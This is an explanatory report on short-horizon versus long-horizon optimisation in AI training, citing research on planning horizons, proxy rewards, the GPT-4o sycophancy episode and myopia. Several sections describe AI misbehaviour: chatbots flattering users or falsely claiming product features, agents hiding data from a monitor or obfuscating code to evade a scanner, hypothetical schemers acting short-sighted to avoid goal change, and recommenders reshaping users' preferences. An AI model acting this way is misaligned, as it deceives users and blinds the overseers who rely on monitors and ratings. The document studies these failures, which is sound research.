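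A chemist who is developing a battery electrolyte wants each experiment to make the next ones more useful, so planning the whole series might seem necessary. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming*, study a method that looks only one experiment ahead. The chemist specifies a prior over the unknown facts and a penalty between 0 and 1 that measures how far the data collected so far fall short of her goal. The method then repeats four steps:

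1. Update the prior with the results so far.
2. Draw one possible version of the facts at random from the updated probabilities.
3. Choose the experiment that would give the lowest expected penalty at the next step if that version were true.
4. Run the experiment and record the result.

Kandasamy and colleagues first show that no useful guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because the first experiment may be a trap like the one in Arora and colleagues' proof. They then prove a bound that holds under any one of three conditions:

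| Condition | What it requires | Factor $B$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic penalties | The penalty depends on at most the last $H$ experiments | $H$ |
| Recoverability | The best next experiment shrinks any disadvantage to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its size | $1/(1-\alpha)$ |
| More data is better | Starting with extra data never raises later expected penalties under the best one-step policy | 2 |

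Only episodic penalties require short-lived effects. Over $n$ experiments, the method's total penalty exceeds that of a one-step optimiser that already knows the facts by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{n\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\Psi_n}{2}}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of experiments available and $\Psi_n$ is the most that $n$ experiments could reveal about the facts. With 10 available experiments, 100 possible versions of the facts and $B=2$, this is at most 0.96 per experiment after 100 experiments and 0.096 after 10,000. Since the penalty can't exceed 1, the bound is almost uninformative for a laboratory that runs a hundred experiments.

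That comparison is with another short-sighted policy. To compete with a policy that plans the whole series, the method also needs diminishing returns. Under that condition, the method's expected success, measured as 1 minus the final penalty, is at least half of what the best such policy achieves with half as many experiments, minus an error term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. Kandasamy and colleagues tested it on problems that included estimating cosmological quantities from supernova data and maximising an electrolyte's conductivity while learning about its viscosity and solvation energy. The method matched or beat specialised methods where these existed, and came close to the one-step optimiser that was given the facts. They didn't compare it with the best long-term plan, so the tests don't show how much worse it did by looking only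 one experiment ahead.

### Short horizons when the model is poor

In the problems so far, a longer horizon does no harm apart from the extra computation. When an optimiser estimates its model from few data, however, a shorter horizon can earn more. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that defines long-term value from the discount factor $\gamma$ that the optimiser uses for planning. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimiser knows them, but has to estimate where actions lead from $n$ observations of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

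$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{short-sightedness}}+\underbrace{\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{model error}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that would be optimal at discount factor $\gamma$ in some environment with the same rewards.

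The short-sightedness term falls to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, while the model-error term grows. At $\gamma=0$, barring ties, only the greedy policy can be optimal, and errors about where actions lead can't change it. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal in some environment. The optimiser then has many more chances to overfit by choosing a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data. More data shrink the model-error term, so the best planning horizon gets longer.

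The bound explains the pattern but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the short-sightedness term alone is 90, while the highest possible value is 100.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$. They estimated each model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random actions and tried a range of planning discount factors. On average, the best discount factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. They also tested a larger problem, where a planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate planning depth worked best there too, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

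In these random environments, though, a short horizon would lose little value even with a perfect model. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so after a few steps it hardly matters where the optimiser started.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, planning with a model built from part of the data and scoring the plan on a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data tested. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, depending on how quickly the model's errors build up around it.

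A short horizon may do best in such a comparison because the model is too poor to predict lasting effects, even if they exist. If the records are too short to contain lasting effects, cross-validation can't distinguish this case from one where effects really are short-lived. When the model is accurate, the structure of the environment matters more. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and of the transitions between states that limit the loss from planning over a short horizon.

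### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked how much planning standard test problems needed. They built complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 environments without chance events: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps.

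They define the effective horizon through a simple search method. At each step, the method tries every sequence of $k$ actions, completes the episode $m$ times with random actions after each sequence, and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. If there are $A$ actions and $m_k$ is the smallest $m$ that finds an optimal policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

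$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\left(k+\log_A m_k\right)$$

With three actions, $k=1$ and 81 random completions, for example, $H_{\text{eff}}$ is $1+\log_3 81=1+4=5$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the method needs $T^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps of experience in total, while the number any method needs in the worst case grows as $A^T$.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected total reward if all later actions were random. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments where PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps, and of 24 of the 60 where it did not. The effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed, compared with 63% for the worst-case bound.

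This result gives weaker support for short-horizon optimisation than it seems to. The method searches only a few steps ahead, but its random completions run to the end of the episode, so it counts every reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an environment that gives all its rewards at the end. Its effective horizon is still short, yet an optimiser that counted only the next few rewards would learn nothing until the episode was nearly over. The result better supports using forecasts, since it shows that even a crude forecast of later value can be enough to rank actions correctly.

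The environments are also popular benchmarks, and many are games designed for people to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some episodes to keep the tables manageable. They acknowledge that computing the effective horizon requires the full table, which nobody has for a new real-world problem. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments with chance events.

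### Tests on language-model agents

More recently, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested language-model agents that answered questions by following links through a database of facts. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and guaranteed that a correct path existed. One agent always took the link that scored best at that step, while another simulated later steps before choosing. As questions required more links, accuracy fell rapidly for the first agent and more slowly for the second.

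Wang and colleagues then forced the methods to start with a particular link. The methods performed equally well when that link was correct, and all of them failed when it was attractive but wrong. In this task, the effect of the first choice lasted until the end.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that chose one database query or search at a time with agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only if a query failed. Across four language models and about 3,000 questions, they found no evidence that either kind was more accurate, but the full-plan agents used a third to a half as much text. "Horizon" here means the number of steps an agent plans before acting. Both kinds of agent aimed at the final answer, so neither was myopic in the sense of ignoring later rewards.

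The two experiments drew some of their questions from the same collection, WebQSP, but early errors had different consequences. In one, an agent could send another query after a failed one, because queries left the database unchanged. In the other, the step-by-step agents of Wang and colleagues rarely recovered after taking a wrong path. The experiments also used different models, which may explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that the effect of an early error depends partly on whether the set-up allows an agent to go back.

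Language models can also be short-sighted about learning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards tend to settle on the best of the few they have tried. In one version of the test, Gemma 2 27B tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten, but only 60% when there were twenty. Reinforcement learning led to a 13% increase in the share of options tried in a test with twenty.

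### Measuring how far effects reach

To measure how far the effects of actions reach in a new domain, an experimenter can pick at random between an action and an alternative at randomly chosen moments, then return control to the usual policy. For each later step $j$, the experimenter compares the average reward $j$ steps after the action with the average $j$ steps after the alternative. The differences show how long the average effect lasts, and their running total shows which horizons would have ranked the two actions correctly.

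The measured duration of an effect depends on what happens after the forced choice. If the usual policy takes over, the measurement includes any repairs it makes. If the experimenter fixes the later actions in advance, the experiment measures how long the effect lasts without repairs. When a machine breaks and its owner always replaces it within three days, the effect lasts at most three days on the first measure and is permanent on the second. The first measure is relevant to a bound based on recovery, and the second to the block bound for short-lived effects.

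Small lasting effects are hard to detect from the reward at a single step. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.01 at one step takes about 39,000 trials of each action, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. If the difference lasts 1,000 steps and the noise at each step is independent, waiting for all 1,000 rewards and adding them up reduces this to about 40 trials of each action.

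Rare effects are harder to detect. Suppose an action earns an extra 0.1 immediately, but one use in 10,000 causes a failure that loses 5,000 in total. The expected loss is 0.5 per use, five times the gain. An experiment with 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of containing no failure, in which case the action would look beneficial at every horizon. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the experimenter needs about 30,000 uses and has to follow each one long enough for a failure to appear.

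No number of trials will reveal harm that begins after the experiment ends, as with the cheap oil, whose harm doesn't show before day 100. Forcing a single action also misses harm that builds up with repetition. One dose of a drug may be safe when a hundred doses aren't. The experimenter would therefore have to force long runs of the same action too, and there are far more possible runs than actions.

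Knowing how a domain works can partly make up for missing long-term data. The shop owner knows that only tins carry over from one day to the next, so she can check Sobel's conditions without waiting for years of sales figures. A company that changes what millions of people read each day doesn't know everything that carries over in its readers. It can measure common, early effects, but has to make assumptions about the rest.

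## What happens when the early measure is optimised

Past records show how an early measure and a later outcome moved together when nobody was choosing actions to raise the measure. A short-horizon optimiser does choose actions for that purpose. People who want to estimate the link from data and people who distrust short horizons therefore divide on a second question, which is whether the link survives once an optimiser works on the measure. (The calculations in this section are the report's own unless the text names a source for them.)

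### High scores are partly luck

Suppose a measure $S$ is the sum of true value $V$ and independent noise $N$, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. On average, $V$ and $N$ then contribute equally to any score, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{2}$$

When true value and the error in the score both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring option is worth, on average, half its score. With 100 options, the highest score averages about 3.5, and the option with that score is worth about 1.8. Choosing with a perfect measure would yield an option worth about 2.5 on average.

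This is a mild problem. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value, and searching more options still helps. Among 10,000 options, the winner is worth about 2.7. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 2 with a noise variance of 1 is worth 1 on average. One that scores 3 after a trial on fewer users, with a noise variance of 3, is worth only 0.75.

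Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a fault that adds 10 to its score. A search through 100 options seldom includes a faulty one, and the winner is worth 1.6 on average. A search through 10,000 includes more good options, but also about ten faulty ones. One of those almost always wins, and the winner's average value drops to 1.1.

### Changing how the score arises

In those examples the optimiser only selects among existing options. It may also be able to change how the score is produced. Suppose users rate a chatbot's answers, and in past records an answer rated 1 point higher was 0.5 points more useful. None of those answers contained flattery. The chatbot then starts flattering users, and each unit of flattery raises its rating by 1 and lowers its usefulness by 0.5. With four units of flattery, its rating rises by 4. Based on the past records, usefulness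 should rise by 2, but it falls by 2.

Flattery, like the tedious drilling in the earlier course example, affects usefulness by a route that bypasses the measure, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help. An analyst can correct for luck with only the variances, but correcting for flattery requires knowing what the optimiser will do, or running a new experiment that follows its actions through to the late outcome. Even that experiment covers only the tricks the optimiser has found so far.

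### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

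In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

According to OpenAI's fuller account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The April account had said that OpenAI already used such feedback to teach its models, but not that this update gave it a new role. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

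Changes that are harmless individually can add up to this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall once approval makes up more than 43% of the weight. If approval starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering one scores higher after both.

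OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. The user test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just optimised, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

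OpenAI then committed to adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking launches over poor behaviour even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. However, the separate effect of that data is unclear, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

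Sycophancy was still measurable a year later. In May 2026, Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's findings from conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user's approval may be an especially poor guide to results on such subjects, since relationship advice can take years to prove good or bad. The figures don't show whether training on ratings caused the sycophancy.

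### Measures kept out of training

A company can hold some measures back from training and use them only as checks. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In their example, an agent learns to make money by emailing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A basic scanner of outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if training penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, and the company loses its warning.

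In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, agents hid an applicant's nationality from a monitor, but apparently not because of pressure from the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so agents earned more for mentioning nationality, yet they still kept it out of their summaries and passed it on in a hidden form. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, although the agents did learn to exploit the information for reward.

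### Ratings given after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. A rater who judges an answer immediately has to predict its consequences, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by what it says. Raters could wait to see what happens, but waiting is slow and can expose real people to harm, so *RLHS* simulates the consequences instead.

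Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. Liang and colleagues give the outcome a true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

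The dataset for each task contained 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customer and the rater. Under immediate feedback, it rated the conversation as soon as the customer had decided. Under hindsight feedback, it first received some information about the result, such as whether the product met the customer's need.

With one common training algorithm, the smaller model Llama 2 7B ended up like this (satisfaction runs from −1 to 1):

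| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of conversations ended in an unsuitable purchase. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

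Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use finished chatbots based on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with half using each kind. Participants rated the service out of 5 after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement they had been given, and everyone rated the service again.

| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
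| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at first ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. First ratings were significantly correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight chatbot, but not among those who used the other. This is fairly direct evidence that optimising a measure can stop it from tracking the outcome, although with about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a weak correlation. People judged only the finished chatbots, so the study doesn't establish that training on human ratings would have had the same effect.

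Hindsight also has a horizon of its own. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see $N$ steps of consequences, the difference in value they observe between two policies is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 36 after 100 steps, out of a possible total of 100, and 0.004 after 1,000. A customer discovers a missing feature on the first day. If a fault appears in the third year, the simulation has to run that long and has to include the fault.

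### Errors in forecasts and errors in outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues respond to this proposal in their paper on MONA. MONA does not address flattery within a single reply, but they argue that feedback based on outcomes can bring back hacks that take several steps, as it did when their loan agent learned to sway a simulated decision-maker. For future systems far more capable than people, they expect it to be safer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and address sycophancy in other ways, such as using AI to help people evaluate answers.

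Hindsight simulation still allows a chatbot to gain by steering decisions, as the loan agent did. Liang and colleagues can keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulation of the world, so a false claim about a television's resolution doesn't change what the television can do. But the claims still affect what the simulated customer buys. In the shop this is harmless, because the outcome measure is correct and steering the customer towards a suitable product is good service. In the loan task, the outcome measure wrongly rewarded decisions based on nationality.

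Both results can be right, because hindsight removes errors caused by a rater's forecast but introduces errors from the measure of the outcome. Neither experiment shows which errors would be larger in a task with both.

An experiment to decide between them would need a task of many steps in which the agent can both make raters too optimistic and game the final result. Researchers would train some agents on forecasts and others on simulated outcomes, using the same raters, and continue training well past the point where the scores look good. They would then compare the agents on a true score that no rater had seen. If the agents trained on simulated outcomes stayed ahead as the tasks grew longer and the agents more capable, that would support Liang and colleagues. If their simulated outcomes kept improving while the true score fell, that would support Farquhar and colleagues. Varying how easily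 agents can mislead raters or game the result would show when each training method works better.

### Progress scored as if it were success

Even an accurate forecast of the future can be a bad reward if the optimiser uses it wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that mix up an end with the means to it. Its example has a common state, a stepping stone and a goal. An attempt to move from the common state reaches the stepping stone with a small probability $\epsilon$. The agent can then stay at the stepping stone or move on to the goal, and it returns from the goal to the common state.

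With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a reward of 100 at the goal, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The best policy always moves and averages 0.97 per step. The worst goes to the stepping stone and stays there, averaging −1 per step.

Suppose the designer's reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1, as encouragement. An agent that stays there collects 5 at every step. An agent that goes on to the goal collects 100 but then waits about 100 steps for another chance, so it averages only about 1 per step. An agent that maximises the designer's reward over the long run therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true average is −1 per step. Any reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone has this effect, so an error of 2 is enough to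 cause it, even though the goal is worth 100.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a reward $\hat r$ that blends true reward with value. Apart from changes of scale and a constant, it satisfies

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V^*$$

They prove that however small $\beta$ is, the agent gets the worst possible average if the goal's reward is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ slightly above 0.02 is enough.

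Such blends can easily arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who compares two clips of an agent's behaviour tends to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The usual learning method assumes that the choice depends only on rewards earned within the clip, so it mistakes the promising position for reward already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves by value in this way, and the system has unlimited comparisons between such moves, the reward it learns is the value function plus a constant.

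Value is an ideal reward for a one-step optimiser, as shown earlier, but it can mislead an optimiser with a longer horizon. Suppose an agent on the stepping stone scores each state by its value. A one-step optimiser compares 99.0 for the goal with 97.1 for staying, so it moves to the goal and averages 0.97 in the long run. A two-step optimiser adds up the scores of the next two states. Going to the goal and then back to the common state totals 99.0, while staying once and then going to the goal totals 196.1. It therefore stays, and makes the same choice every time it replans, so the extra step of foresight lowers its long-run average from the best to the worst. Subtracting the value of the present state at each step, as with share prices, would remove the double counting.

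Marklund and colleagues argue that an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't visit the high-reward states often and can easily return to or remain in a state that has high value but low reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with compulsive habits. It might repeatedly ask patients to resist a habit for one minute and never extend the time, because a cured patient would stop coming and bring no more reward.

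The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical, so neither shows how common the problem is. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes one remedy, a method that uses the same choices to estimate reward and value as separate quantities. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method can separate the two perfectly. Van Roy also suggests that a system keep learning after training and ask people what they want when a mistake would be serious.

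### Judges who change

So far, true value has been a fixed quantity that a measure may track well or badly. It may not be fixed if an action changes the preferences of the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 each time. If doing nothing scores 0, exposing him at every one of $H$ steps earns

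$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

The total is negative at $H=1$, zero at $H=2$ and positive from $H=3$ upwards, so an optimiser with a horizon of three or more steps converts Bob, but a one-step optimiser does not. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person would give better long-run ratings than the original one ever could, an optimiser with a long enough horizon will change them.

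A short horizon helps here because it rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded only later, but it doesn't help when the influence is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait. Hindsight doesn't solve the problem either. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so if only his final judgement counts, converting him is the best choice even at a horizon of one. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction has the same difficulty, which Liang and colleagues avoided because the customer's requirement stayed the same throughout.

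Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count:

| Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment, added up | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their final judgement | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Their initial judgement | Can lock in present views or pursue them to later misery |
| The one they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping their views improve |
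| Their judgement at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May permit almost nothing |
| Their judgement of the present step alone | Misses later harm and limits performance |
| One judgement that the designer selects as correct | Someone has to justify the selection |
| All judgements they could come to hold, none of which may prefer inaction | May leave inaction as the only choice |

Optimising for the initial judgement can still harm the person, even though changing Bob later can't improve a score fixed at the start. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition urges him to write, and keeps urging him after he has come to hate it.

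These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often AI systems change people's preferences in practice, but they illustrate why better data on long-term satisfaction wouldn't settle every dispute about an early measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. A pupil who dislikes music lessons at first and later loves them could give the same ratings as Bob, and both would say afterwards that they were glad to have changed.

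## Whether short-horizon training produces short-horizon behaviour

A one-step objective gives a recommender no reason to convert Bob, but this protects him only if the trained system has the same horizon as its objective. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the first is not enough to produce the second. A safety guarantee about how a system will behave needs myopic cognition. (The small calculations in this section are the report's own.)

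### No credit for setting things up

In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that learning from one example at a time discourages far-sighted strategies. Suppose a network could answer question 1 slightly worse in a way that makes question 2 much easier. Let $\theta$ be the parameters behind its first answer, $x_2$ the second question, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the losses on the two questions. Changing $\theta$ affects the total loss in two ways:

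$$\frac{d(L_1+L_2)}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial x_2}\frac{dx_2}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training leaves out the last term because it treats each question as given. If the manipulation raises $L_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $L_2$ by 1, the total falls by 0.9, but training responds only to the 0.1 increase and so discourages the manipulation.

In a real network the same parameters may affect both answers, so success on question 2 could accidentally strengthen whatever caused the manipulation. Demski thinks such a strategy would be fragile, because other parts of the network, which he compares to parasites, can answer the easy question just as well without taking the loss from the manipulation. They therefore share the credit and eventually take over.

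Suppose a predictor weights two hypotheses by their past accuracy. One loses accuracy by manipulating, and its manipulation works only while it has most of the weight. It starts with 90%, and each round the lost accuracy cuts its odds against the other hypothesis, the parasite, by a tenth. After 21 rounds it has less than half the weight and the manipulation stops. Shah had suggested that short-sightedness arises because learning algorithms treat their examples as independent. Demski replied that manipulation would also die out this way in Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that makes no such assumption.

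Reinforcement learning normally credits an action for later rewards only within the same episode. Demski's argument therefore applies at the boundaries between episodes, and in a one-step method like MONA, every step is a boundary.

### Different goals with the same score

Demski's argument is about strategies that lose reward during training. Hubinger objected that a far-sighted system need not lose any, because it could show "pseudo-myopic behavior", acting short-sighted in training to further its long-term goals. He also thought training might find far-sighted systems more easily because they can be simpler. For instance, "collect stamps" is a shorter instruction than "collect stamps until midnight".

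Demski had already allowed for part of this. If a single planning component produces all of a network's good results, it also gets all the credit, and rivals that don't understand its strategy can't exploit it. He added that such a component could still have short-sighted goals.

Hubinger has also argued that a long-term goal can raise a system's score. Suppose developers reward a program for every stamp it collects each day, but the program wants only blue ones, which make up 60 of the day's 100 stamps. If it cares only about today, it collects the 60 blue stamps. If it wants blue stamps for years to come, it may collect all 100 to stop training from changing its goal. A program that wants all of today's stamps also collects 100. Training favours the last two programs over the first, but those two earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which of them training produces.

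*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, generalises the point by describing three kinds of motivation that can all lead to the behaviour training favours most strongly. A system may want its motivations to shape the AI that developers deploy, or want something close to that, such as reward. It may be a schemer, which wants some further result of having that influence. Or it may have a patchwork of other motives that happen to produce the favoured behaviour.

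Proving that a system is short-sighted would not settle whether it is safe. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term goal. In its example, pressing a button earns 1 now and loses 10 in the next episode. An agent whose immediate goal is "do not press the button" is completely myopic, yet it refrains from pressing, as a far-sighted agent would.

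### An outer loop that selects for patience

Developers can also undo short-sightedness by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learner would begin to change its own future inputs when they added a second layer of training. Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

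| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step and 1 less on the next. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 per step, while always cooperating averages 0. The researchers wanted a short-sighted agent, so they counted defecting as a pass. Agents trained by policy gradient with a discount factor of 0 almost always passed.

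The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After every $T$ steps, it replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. It judged each learner by its reward on the last of the $T$ steps. A learner that had been cooperating entered that step in a better position, so the outer loop tended to copy it. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards and discount factor had not changed. Larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements made cooperation more common.

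A companion prediction test gave similar results. The learner predicted two random numbers. Guessing above 0.5 for one removed the variation in the other on the next step, but added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step. Learners without an outer loop almost never guessed above 0.5, while those with one often did.

Demski's parasites cannot prevent cooperation here because each learner plays in its own copy of the environment. No other learner can benefit from its earlier cooperation, and the outer loop credits the whole learner for the result. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between environments at every step. One learner's cooperation then benefits the next to arrive, which in effect makes parasites possible again. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and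 $T=1$ cooperation sometimes stayed as high as 20%.

Agents sometimes cooperated at $T=1$ even without context swapping, although the outer loop then optimises no further ahead than the inner one. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop was picking up a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and so earns more. To check this, they trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because these agents tended to repeat actions, the rewards for repeated actions, which are −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, counted more in their estimates.

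*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a version of this that an agent could reach by reasoning. In the button example, an agent may conclude that its predecessor reasons the same way it does. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if neither does, it gets 0, so it refrains even though it cares only about the present episode. Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. If a press takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent also refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step.

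A commenter on the essay expects current training to discourage such cooperation, because policy-gradient methods reinforce individual actions and pressing gives more reward on the current step. Selection among whole policies, as in population-based training, could favour cooperation. Engineers also select among whole policies, though more weakly, when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. Picking one of 16 versions provides at most 4 bits of selection, far less than copying the winners hundreds of times during training, but nobody knows how much selection is needed to produce cooperation.

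Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Recommenders trained with an outer loop became accurate faster, and they changed users' interests and the mix of user types faster. After a few hundred steps, the users were often all of one type. At accuracies below 60%, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly capable recommenders seem to have exploited their influence on users. Context swapping didn't work in this experiment.

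These were tiny learners in worlds that the researchers had built to reward manipulation. Language models also influence their own future inputs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a chatbot and its user as a system in which the model's answers affect later prompts, and notes that AI companies test new models on recorded conversations with earlier ones. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied models trained on text generated by earlier models, and found that quality and diversity deteriorated less when the original human data were of higher quality and more varied in meaning. Neither study tests whether a model learns to exploit its influence on future inputs, as the agents in the prisoner's dilemma did.

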